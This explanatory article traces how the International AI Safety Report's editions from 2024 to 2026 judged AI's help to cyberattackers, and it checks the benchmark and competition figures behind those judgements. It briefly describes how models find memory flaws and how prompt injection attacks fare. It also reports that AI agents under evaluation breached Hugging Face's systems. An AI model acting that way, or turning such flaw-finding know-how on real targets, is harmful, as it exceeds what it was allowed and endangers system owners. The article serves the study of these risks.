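# What the International AI Safety Report says about AI and cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

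## What is the International AI Safety Report and who writes it?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications that summarise research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The report covers what these systems can do, what harm they could cause and which technical measures might reduce that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. The British government commissioned it and provides the secretariat. About thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate experts who comment on the drafts.

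The International AI Safety Report has covered cyberattacks from the start. Between May 2024 and February 2026, it assessed several times how far AI can help someone find flaws in software and use them to break in. The models changed a great deal over those 21 months. Read in order, the publications show what a large group of experts thought the evidence supported at each date.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

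The Report began at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries attending, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on the "State of the Science" of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. The founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), set terms that still apply. Bengio would be chair, and a panel of government representatives would advise. The writers would summarise existing research rather than produce their own, and would not make recommendations on policy or regulation.

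The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The UK government then expected the final version by the end of the year, but it came out in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. The final version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or the 2025 edition, has the shorter title that the series has kept.

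In October 2025, Bengio and the new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, published a First Key Update, a shorter report between full editions. They gave their reason in the title of an accompanying opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, October 2025) covers new capabilities and what they mean for several risks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, November 2025) covers safeguards and risk management.

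The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. The writers narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They still treated cyberattacks as a separate subject, but no longer did so for bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects.

| Publication | Date | Where it covers cyberattacks | Length |
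| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | Section 4.1.3, "Cyber offence" | About one page |
| 2025 edition | 29 January 2025 | Section 2.1.3, "Cyber offence", pages 72 to 78 | Seven pages |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | A section among those on risks | Part of a short report |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | No separate section | Passing mentions |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | Section 2.1.3, "Cyberattacks", pages 57 to 63 | Seven pages |

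The difference in length matters when comparing one year with another. The interim report covers cyberattacks on a single page, which left room for a judgement and a handful of references but little description of the studies behind them. The two full editions can be compared more fairly. The Second Key Update adds little to the comparison because it refers readers to the First Key Update for cyber risks. It mentions hacking only to illustrate a difficulty for developers, which is that the strong coding ability honest customers value could also help attackers.

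Bengio also co-chairs a different body with a similar task, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 covering seven domains, including agriculture, education, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report gives the UN panel's broader remit as one reason for narrowing its own.

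### Who writes and who comments

The interim report had 75 contributors, the 2025 edition had 96, and the 2026 edition had more than 100. These figures include government nominees and senior advisers, and most of the people counted did not write the text. The writing team for the 2026 edition had a little over 30 members.

Outside specialists first review early drafts of the parts they know. The writers then produce a consolidated draft, which goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees of governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN; to senior advisers, mostly well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan; and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. Every full edition states that the writers have "full discretion" over the content.

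These rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short February 2024 document of principles and procedures written for the first report. They give Bengio the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. The Panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat look for consensus among its members. If they find none, Bengio decides, and a member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

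The UK government drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) when it drew up these principles. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the members of the Expert Advisory Panel neither write the Report nor vote on it. The 2026 edition describes their role as "technical feedback only". *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the work as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. This means that governments support the exercise and sent people to review it, not that China or France has agreed to a particular sentence about hacking. Each edition includes a disclaimer to the same effect about the governments' views.

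The nominees come from different kinds of institutions. For the 2025 edition, the American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce, the Chinese nominee at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Japanese nominee at Sony. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) lists 29 nominating nations, and the United States is no longer among them.

Companies also take part in the review. The interim report's acknowledgements name none, but those of the 2025 edition list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, among others, and OpenAI joined for 2026. No company or government could insist on a change. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the web page where that edition first appeared, goes further and states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. Taken literally, that is too strong,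 because the same page describes the companies' comments as valuable and reports that the writers included feedback where needed. The secretariat is also based in a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which itself tests AI models for hacking ability.

Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the interim report and the 2025 edition, with Sören Mindermann as scientific lead. Clare and Prunkl took over for the Key Updates and the 2026 edition. Some people stayed on, including Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who was in the writing group for all three main publications. Still, when the wording about cyberattacks changes between editions, the reason may be new evidence, or a new author may have put the same view in other words.

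The International AI Safety Report can assess how much AI helps an attacker and describe what a safeguard does, but it cannot make recommendations, so it leaves governments to decide whether to require that safeguard.

### The date on the cover and the asterisk in the notes

The evidence in each publication is older than its release date. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, nearly eight weeks before publication. In between, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, which scored far higher than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front of the edition, in which he wrote that earlier gains in programming and science had brought more evidence of risks such as cyberattacks. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments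 were finished, and said there was not yet any evidence of o3's real-world effects.

The seven pages on cyber offence therefore reflect what the writers knew in early December 2024, and the studies they cite tested even older models. Shorter publications reduce this delay but don't remove it. The First Key Update, dated mid-October 2025, gives the best models' scores on one difficult exam as of August. The Report's judgements are best read as applying to the models that researchers had tested, some of which had successors by the day of publication.

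The report marks works from AI companies with an asterisk, both in the reference lists and beside the reference numbers in the text. The mark applies to research papers as well as press releases and product pages. In the interim report, for example, Meta's research paper on its Llama 2 models has an asterisk, while papers from the research group Epoch have none. In that report's cyber section, four references support the statement that AI systems could manage simple hacking tasks, and three support the statement that the systems failed at longer, multi-step tasks. Only one reference in each group has an asterisk, so neither statement depends on companies alone.

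An asterisk does not mean that a source is good or bad. AI companies can test a model before its release and watch how customers misuse it. Outsiders can seldom do either, so some of the evidence on cyberattacks could hardly come from anyone else. But the companies also have products to sell and a reputation for safety to protect. This matters in the 2026 edition, which relies on AI companies' security analyses in its summary of how real attackers use AI.

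A source without an asterisk has not necessarily been peer-reviewed. Because the field moves fast, the 2024 principles allow sources that have not been, but ask for "high-quality" ones. The interim report's criteria for quality include making an original contribution, describing methods and their limits clearly, and considering objections fairly.

### The security terms, in one example

Suppose a company makes online booking software for dental clinics, and one of its programmers makes a mistake that would let an outsider read patients' records without a password. Security specialists call such a flaw, in software or hardware, a vulnerability. This one sits in the program for two years and does no harm because nobody knows about it.

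In March a thief finds the flaw. The thief still needs a working method to get the records, and spends a week writing a small program that uses the flaw to fetch them. That program is an exploit, which is any code or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Running it against a clinic is called exploiting the vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills, and a person or an AI system may be able to do the first but not the second.

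The company does not yet know about the vulnerability, so the clinics have no patch to install. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know of it or has not yet patched it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the problem.

In April one clinic notices something odd and calls the company. Ten days later the company releases a patch, a small change to the program that removes the flaw, and the vulnerability stops being a zero-day. Half the clinics install the patch that week, others wait for the technician who comes once a month, and a few never read the email about it. The thief's exploit still works against every clinic that hasn't installed the patch. The interim report notes that patching takes labour and time, and that attackers can meanwhile break into systems that nobody has fixed.

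If an honest researcher had found the flaw first, the discovery would have led to the patch, and the thief would have had less time or none. An AI system that is good at finding vulnerabilities can therefore help attackers or defenders.

The theft took more than an exploit. The thief had to learn which clinics use the program, choose one, get in, find the records, copy them without drawing attention and find a buyer. An attack chain is the sequence of steps from surveying the target to stealing data or doing damage. If a necessary step fails and the thief finds no way round it, the attack fails, however good the exploit was.

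To test hacking skill without attacking a real clinic, an examiner can build a copy of the clinic's booking program with a flaw in it and hide a string of characters, the "flag", where only someone who has broken in can read it. Whoever submits the right string has solved the puzzle. Specialists call this exercise a capture-the-flag, or CTF. A computer can mark it by comparing two strings, which makes CTFs convenient for testing AI models. But the contestant already knows there is a flaw to find, and usually no one is trying to stop the break-in.

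## What did each edition conclude about AI and cyberattacks?

In May 2024 the International AI Safety Report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. By February 2026 it reported strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. Two other conclusions changed much less. No edition found that AI could reliably carry out a long attack without people, and none settled whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

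Each full edition gives its judgement of a risk in at least three places, and the versions do not always agree. The judgement appears in the executive summary, in the "key information" box that opens the section on that risk, and in the text below the box.

### The interim report, May 2024

The interim report gave cyber offence two bullet points. In one, it said that general-purpose AI "could uplift the cyber expertise of individuals", which would make effective attacks easier for malicious users, and that defenders could use the same tool. It added that AI can automate and scale some operations, such as social engineering, which means deceiving people, for instance with a false email, rather than breaking into a machine.

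The main judgement, in the other bullet point, is that there was "no substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks "which could tip the balance" in the attackers' favour. The executive summary omits the part about the balance, which makes its claim broader. Someone who read only the box could suppose that AI already automated some sophisticated tasks, just not the ones that would favour attackers. The text below the box fits the summary better: AI systems had solved basic exercises and broken into a very insecure website, but appeared unable to complete tasks that need planning over many steps.

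"No substantial evidence" describes the state of research, and AI might still have had an ability that nobody had yet demonstrated. The report's highlights list AI-enabled hacking among the risks that "could emerge" as capabilities advance, and note that researchers disagreed about the likelihood. The cyber section does not discuss real attackers' use of AI, but it is only a page long, so the omission does not amount to a finding that there was none.

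### The 2025 edition, January 2025

Eight months later, the writers spent seven pages on the subject, and this time they rated the risk. In the box, Bengio and the writing group stated that attackers "are beginning to use general-purpose AI" and that this presents "growing but currently limited risks". They wrote that AI had shown ability in "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks". They did not define low or medium complexity, but another bullet point gives a rough scale. Research prototypes had found and exploited vulnerabilities that take the fastest human teams minutes to find, but struggled with more complex cases.

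The International AI Safety Report said that state-sponsored groups were "actively exploring AI to survey target systems". Exploring AI is less than relying on it, and surveying a target is only the first step in an attack. The report also said that expert knowledge was "still essential", although AI reduces the effort and knowledge an attacker needs.

The last bullet point begins "In principle, the risk appears at least partially manageable", but a warning follows that rapid progress makes large-scale risks in the near term hard to rule out. A dagger in the box's heading also refers readers to Bengio's note about o3, which alerted them that models had improved since the "currently limited" assessment.

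The key findings at the front of the edition list AI-enabled hacking, previously described as something that "could emerge", among the risks for which evidence "is gradually emerging". They also say that experts interpret this evidence differently.

### The two Key Updates, October and November 2025

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered biological weapons and cyberattacks in a single bullet point, stating that AI capabilities are "uplifting both biological and cyber threats while also strengthening defenses". The interim report of May 2024 had said that AI could uplift a person's expertise. The update dropped "could" and applied "uplift" to the threat instead. This is a stronger claim, because more people with better skills do not necessarily cause more damage.

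The same bullet point refers to "national authorities" who predict that AI will make cybercrime more accessible and effective in the coming years. The corresponding section names one, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects with 95 to 100% confidence that AI will make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027. The centre's forecast is the only judgement in any of the Report's cyber sections with a numerical confidence level.

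In a three-paragraph section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI's performance in tests "is translating into real-world impacts", both good and bad. They still saw significant weaknesses in AI's ability to carry out full attacks without human guidance, and concluded that people and AI working together were "the primary near-term threat". The list of highlights at the front doesn't mention cyberattacks.

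Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, made no new judgement about how much AI helps hackers. They noted that coding ability can be misused and that cyber capabilities are among the main subjects of companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will test and control their most capable models. They wrote more about attacks on AI systems than about attacks that use AI. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, and attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

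No third Key Update appears to have followed. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *Second key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still mentions only two.

### The 2026 edition, February 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says AI "can execute or assist with several of the tasks" in a cyberattack. It says there is now "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups actively use AI in their attacks. But it says cause and effect are hard to establish, so whether AI has increased the "overall scale and severity" of attacks remains uncertain.

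The strong evidence shows that attackers use AI, but it doesn't establish what effect this has had, including whether it has led to more attacks.

The report was less consistent about this in the text below the box. It said that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale", and that only its exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. The box leaves the question of scale open, and that position is better supported. Later in the same paragraph, the report acknowledged that causation can be difficult to establish, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. A table of threats in the same section described AI's role in the growth of data theft as limited and probably secondary to other factors.

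The 2026 report called AI systems "particularly good" at discovering vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. As evidence, it cited a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities, described in a box as being "in real software". The software was real, but the organisers had added the vulnerabilities counted in that figure. The main text of the report explained this, and the First Key Update, which gave the same figure, called the vulnerabilities "synthetic". The 2026 summary and box did not mention it.

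The report concluded that AI automates more of the work in cyberattacks than before but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". It noted at least one real incident in which people stepped in only at critical decision points. According to the executive summary, it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

| Publication | Capability | Real use | Autonomy | Offence-defence balance | Degree of confidence |
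| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report, May 2024 | Basic tasks; "no substantial evidence yet" for automating sophisticated ones | Not discussed | Multi-step tasks appear out of reach | No substantial evidence of a shift towards attackers | Tentative; rests on an absence of evidence |
| 2025 edition, January 2025 | "Low- and medium-complexity" tasks | Attackers "beginning to use" AI; state-sponsored groups "exploring" it | No real-world intrusion by a published system acting alone | "Remains unclear" | Risk "currently limited", but large-scale risks hard to rule out |
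| First Key Update, October 2025 | Finds and patches flaws; competes with top human teams | State-linked and criminal groups "actively using" AI | "Significant weaknesses" in full attacks without human guidance | "Currently unclear" | No overall grade; one agency's forecast at 95 to 100% |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No new judgement; coding ability open to misuse | No judgement | No judgement on attacks | No judgement | None given |
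| 2026 edition, February 2026 | "Particularly good" at finding flaws and writing malicious code | "Strong evidence" of use by criminals and state-sponsored groups | "Cannot yet" attack autonomously; at least one semi-autonomous case | "Remains uncertain" | Strong on use, uncertain on scale and severity |

### From "could" to "do"

The shift from describing possible use of AI in cyberattacks to reporting actual use is clearest in the executive summaries. The 2024 summary says AI "might also be maliciously used" for cyber offence. The 2025 summary says it "can make it easier or faster" to conduct attacks, and the 2026 summary says criminals and state-associated attackers "are actively using" it.

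These verbs make different claims, not the same claim with growing confidence. The writers need a successful test to say that AI can do something, but they need evidence from someone who has watched attackers to say that attackers use it. Either claim can be true without the other. Criminals might ignore an AI system that passes every test, or they might use a weak one for a chore such as translating a technical document, a use that companies reported seeing.

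The change to "are using" followed new evidence. The 2025 edition cited two sources for its statement that state-sponsored attackers were exploring AI, and the 2026 edition cited five for a similar statement. All the sources carry the asterisk that marks company work. The 2026 edition's list of key developments says that "security analyses by AI companies" "indicate" use by malicious actors. The box uses the phrase "strong evidence" without mentioning the companies.

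The progression is also clearer in the summaries than in the full text. In the body of the section, the May 2024 interim report already stated, without "could" or "might", that AI systems "reduce the cost, technical know-how, and expertise needed" for attacks. The same paragraph ended more cautiously, saying that AI "could be useful for attackers". Quoting only the first statement can make the 2024 report sound as certain as the 2026 report.

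The 2026 International AI Safety Report still discusses fully automated cyberattacks as a hypothetical. It says they "would remove the bottleneck of human involvement", which could let attackers operate at much greater scale.

### The hedges that stayed

The interim report said that no substantial evidence pointed to a shift in the offence-defence balance towards attackers. The 2025 edition, the First Key Update and the 2026 edition describe the balance as "unclear" or "uncertain". The interim wording was slightly different and more reassuring, because it treated the existing balance as the default. The later reports did not find that attackers were winning, but they no longer presented the absence of such evidence as their main conclusion.

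Each edition also qualified its claims about AI autonomy, but the qualification covered fewer tasks over time. The May 2024 edition said AI appeared unable to complete multi-step tasks. The January 2025 edition said no published system had broken into a real network by itself. The October 2025 edition described AI as weak at "full attack sequences without human guidance". The February 2026 edition made an exception only for fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks.

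New evidence explains the last of these steps. In November 2025, an AI developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort. The disclosure came after the First Key Update but just in time for the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

According to the 2026 box, AI systems "cannot yet" execute attacks autonomously, and fully autonomous attacks "have not been reported". The absence of reports is weak support for the claim about ability, because it depends on what people have seen and chosen to publish, and an attacker has little reason to publish. The text below the box is more exact: AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The word "reliably" matters because an attacker who can try a thousand targets may not need a method that works every time.

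The 2026 edition's statement that nobody had reported an autonomous attack also dates quickly, because it covers the record only up to the end of November 2025. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, assessed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the breach as a case in "a real system, not a laboratory". The brief is not a revision of the 2026 edition.

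### The hedges that went

Four phrases from the January 2025 edition have no equivalent in the February 2026 edition's box: "currently limited", "low- and medium-complexity", "still essential" (describing expert knowledge), and "at least partially manageable".

The First Key Update contains none of them either, but it has only three paragraphs for the whole subject and had to leave most things out. The 2026 edition has as much room as its predecessor, so lack of space cannot explain why it does not bring back "currently limited". The team may have stopped believing it, or may have preferred, under new lead writers, to describe the evidence and let readers judge the level of risk. The second explanation fits the rest of the box, which gives no overall level of risk. The omission is not a finding that the risk had become large.

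The International AI Safety Report later replaced the phrase "low- and medium-complexity" with percentages and rankings, drawing on new results from competitions held in 2025. But the share of flaws that a system finds does not show how hard those flaws were, which the older phrase was at least meant to describe. The box also says that the system that found 77% of the flaws placed in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human, but the text below it does not discuss this ranking.

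The 2026 International AI Safety Report presents some evidence against the earlier claim that expert knowledge is essential. It describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools, which "lower the skill threshold" for attackers. But it also says that people still supply strategy and step in when the AI makes mistakes, so the earlier claim is narrowed rather than withdrawn.

The 2026 edition no longer calls the risk "at least partially manageable", and the change seems to reflect its format as much as the evidence. It discusses mitigations and challenges for policymakers in separate passages, and the box covers both. The box lists two kinds of remedy, detecting malicious use and improving defences with AI, and one difficulty, which is that safeguards strict enough to stop attackers can also hamper defenders. The text adds that attackers can avoid oversight altogether by running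 capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. The edition does not draw an overall conclusion from these points about whether the risk is manageable.

The Report's cyber sections use "likely", "very likely" and "strong evidence" without defining them, whereas the IPCC ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The terms also vary within a single edition. The 2026 Report says in its introduction that harms from cybersecurity vulnerabilities "now have robust empirical evidence". Its cyber section says that incident reports and threat-intelligence reports, the main sources on attackers' use of AI, "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI. Both can be true, since it is easier to show that harm occurs than to show that AI caused more of it. But someone who reads only the introduction will think the matter more settled than the cyber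 section suggests.

### From "Cyber offence" to "Cyberattacks"

The section is titled "Cyber offence" in the interim report and the 2025 edition, "Cyber offence and defence" in the First Key Update, and "Cyberattacks" in the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the last change and still uses "cyber offence" for the same thing. All four versions focus on how far AI helps people find and exploit vulnerabilities, what people must still do themselves, and what defenders gain.

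The scope changed slightly between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 edition discusses threats that attackers hide in hardware and gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities. The 2026 section leaves out hardware but has a separate box on AI systems as targets. The box covers prompt injection and tampering, which means interfering with an AI system during its development so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. It describes such attacks as especially serious when an organisation relies on the AI system for its defence.

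The interim report and the First Key Update mention that AI coding assistants may introduce vulnerabilities into programmers' code, but the cyber sections of the two full editions do not.

Differences in how the editions treat social engineering matter most when comparing them. In May 2024, it was the only kind of operation that the writers named in the box as open to automation. The 2025 edition described phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access, as one step in a typical attack. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues excluded phishing and other purely social-engineering attacks from the section's scope and kept them in the table of threats only for comparison. There they judged it "very likely" that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025, a stronger term than they used for data theft or the development of new attacks. The section's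 uncertainty about scale and severity therefore does not cover the kind of attack for which the writers were most confident that AI had made a difference.

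## What showed that AI can find vulnerabilities?

The International AI Safety Report cites three main pieces of evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities: a test on a web server, a flaw that a Google system found in a database program, and the final of a US government competition. In all three, the AI could read the program's source code, the text that programmers write.

### How a model looks for a flaw

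Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but copies in whatever the user types. A name of 300 characters spills over into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take control of the program. To find such flaws, a language model reads the code for places where the program accepts an input without checking it, then writes an input that should trigger the suspected flaw. Ordinary software runs the program on that input with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and prints an error when it touches memory it shouldn't. If no error appears, the model receives the program's output and tries again.

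The error message matters because language models can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. An input that crashes the program every time is much harder to dispute, although it doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Before language models, specialists relied heavily on fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones cause a crash. Fuzzing doesn't require an understanding of the code, but it works badly when the program accepts only inputs that follow strict rules. The 2025 edition said that such traditional methods were still dominant for finding flaws in source code.

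Breaking into an unknown system is harder. An attacker usually can't read the code that runs there, may not know which version it is, and can't crash it repeatedly without being noticed. The 2025 edition added that one wrong character can ruin an attempt and that the target often gives no useful feedback. The 2026 edition warned that results from reading source code "do not reliably transfer" to systems whose code the attacker can't see. But much important software is open source, meaning that anyone can read and copy its code, so an attacker can often search their own copy of a program for flaws that the target's copy may share.

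### Fourteen flaws in one web server

The 2025 edition included a chart of AI's progress on several hacking tests. The largest jump was from OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024), which detected 21% of vulnerabilities, to its o1 (September 2024), which detected 79%. According to the caption, these were results on the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its health counterpart, ARPA-H.

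The result comes from a test run outside the competition. Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024), in *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark*, tested six models on one program that the organisers had prepared for the semifinal and later released. The program was a copy of Nginx, a widely used web server, with 14 flaws put in on purpose. An early version of o1, called o1-preview, triggered 11 of them and GPT-4o triggered three. With 14 flaws in total, each one changes a model's score by about seven percentage points. Mavroudis was also in the Report's writing group.

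The paper gives lower percentages, 64.71% and 17.65%, because Ristea and colleagues divided by 17. The flaws are numbered up to 17, but numbers 6, 7 and 16 are missing, and the results table has only 14 rows. The 2025 edition's percentages are correct for these counts.

The caption's claim that o1 was "autonomously detecting" the flaws is a more serious problem, because Ristea and colleagues had already done most of the searching. They gave each model the files that contained the flaw, the code of the small test program that would receive the model's input, and the type of error to cause. They also repaired the other flaws so that these would not distract the model. The model then had up to eight attempts to write an input that caused the error. Writing such an input takes real skill, which many programmers lack.

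In one failed attempt, GPT-4o wrote a request with a header long enough to overflow the memory, but labelled it GET when only a TRACE request would reach the flaw. Changing that one word would have fixed the attack. In another, o1-preview picked the right header but did not use the unusual option that the attack required. A person with modest experience might have corrected either mistake, so the scores probably understate what a model and a person could have done together.

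The chart also made progress look smoother than it was, because it showed only the best new model of each month. OpenAI released o1-mini in the same month as o1-preview, and it triggered two flaws. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also triggered two, one fewer than the June version. In late 2024, o1-preview was far ahead of the other models on this test. It took about a minute and a half per answer on average, compared with 18 seconds for GPT-4o, but it needed far fewer attempts, so the whole test cost $31 instead of $75.

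A later version of the test, HonestCyberEval, appears in a chart in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues describe it there as a test of "automated software exploitation", a description much closer to what the models had to do.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

In autumn 2024, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted there. Big Sleep is an AI agent, a language model with tools that let it read code, run programs and decide on its next step. SQLite is a small database engine built into phones, web browsers and many other products.

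Google's researchers chose where the agent should look. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with the programmers' description of it, asking whether a related flaw remained elsewhere in the program. Starting from one of these changes, the agent found a memory error and produced an input that triggered it. The researchers reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before the faulty code had reached an official release.

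The 2025 edition's key-information box said that AI was used "to find and fix" this flaw, but it was the developers who fixed it after AI found it. The text below the box said only that the discovery had led to a fix.

The SQLite find was better evidence of searching than the Nginx test, since the agent had no guarantee that there was anything to find. But a single success doesn't show how often such searches fail, and Google's staff had narrowed the search considerably. DARPA (2024) reported that systems in the August semifinal of its competition had already found a real bug in SQLite, but that was a different flaw.

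AI systems found more vulnerabilities within a year. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, Google announced in summer 2025 that Big Sleep had autonomously discovered roughly 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software. Shortly before that, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were not specialised for security, had found 15 zero-days in open-source projects. The 2026 edition could have made a stronger case for its conclusion by mentioning the 20 zero-days, but it used a single Big Sleep find as its example, a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine.

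### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA wanted defensive systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software on their own. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database, the teams' code and conversations with the finalists.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each received $85,000 worth of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Once the round began, the teams could not touch their systems, which ran for about 143 hours. The organisers sent the systems whole programs to examine, as well as newly changed code, as a developer might in ordinary work. A system scored up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to six for a working patch. Late answers earned less, and inaccurate ones brought penalties.

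For the scored challenges, the organisers added 63 vulnerabilities to 24 real open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old flaws but changing the details so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. They also supplied test programs that the systems could use to feed inputs to the software, so the systems did not have to do all the work that a real search requires.

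In October 2025, the First Key Update reported that "one AI system" found 77% of the synthetic vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. Three details in that account need correcting, starting with the percentages.

They were right when DARPA first announced them. The organisers believed that they had planted 70 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43, or 77% and 61%. A recount brought the number of planted flaws down to 63. In the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the same 54 and 43 flaws come to 86% and 68%. (The text of that announcement says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 out of 54 would be 80%. The editor's note below it has the right base.)

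The First Key Update's second mistake is the phrase "one AI system". DARPA wrote that "competitors' systems" discovered 54 flaws "in total", and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the announcement, listed such totals as aggregate results. A flaw counted if any of the seven systems found it. Zhang and colleagues' flaw-by-flaw results show that no finalist found more than 33 of the 63.

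| Who found or patched the planted flaws | Found | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All semifinalists together, August 2024 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| All finalists together, as first announced in August 2025 | 54 of 70 (77%) | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| All finalists together, corrected | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Best single finalist | 33 of 63 (52%) | 26 of 63 (41%) |

The Report therefore gave too low a figure for the group and much too high a one for any single system.

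DARPA's figure of 54 million lines seems to count the same software several times. The sizes that Zhang and colleagues list for the 24 projects add up to roughly 10 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. About half of that is Wireshark, which the organisers used in seven challenges.

The finalists also used conventional tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to AI. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the same 63 flaws, it found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, because they meant them to test patching.

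The fuzzer had advantages over the finalists. The researchers ran it only on the test programs that led to a flaw, with plenty of computing power for each, whereas the finalists had to decide where to use their resources. Still, its result means that the figure of 54 doesn't measure what language models added. Their contribution is clearest in the 22 flaws that the finalists found and the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute that advantage largely to language models, which could work out what kind of input a program would accept.

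Much of the difference between the teams came from ordinary engineering. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that just applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A low score could mean that a program had crashed, so the results are weaker evidence of the models' limits than they seem.

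The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws in the projects, which DARPA passed on to the software's maintainers. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C, and CyberScoop reported that the systems had patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the others. These 18 findings come closest to answering the Report's question of whether AI can find flaws in software that people actually use. But no one can calculate what percentage of the real flaws the systems found, because no one knows how many the projects contained.

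### How the 77% changed in retelling

The 2026 edition repeated the 77% figure and still credited it to a single AI system. The summary and the key-information box did not mention that the organisers had planted the flaws, so a reader could easily conclude that an AI agent can find about three-quarters of the flaws in an ordinary program, although nobody has measured what share it can find.

The box combined results from two competitions. Its ranking, in the top 5% of more than 400 teams, can't come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which had 42 teams in its semifinal, seven in its final, and no human players in either. The ranking probably comes from a capture-the-flag contest in which AI systems competed against people.

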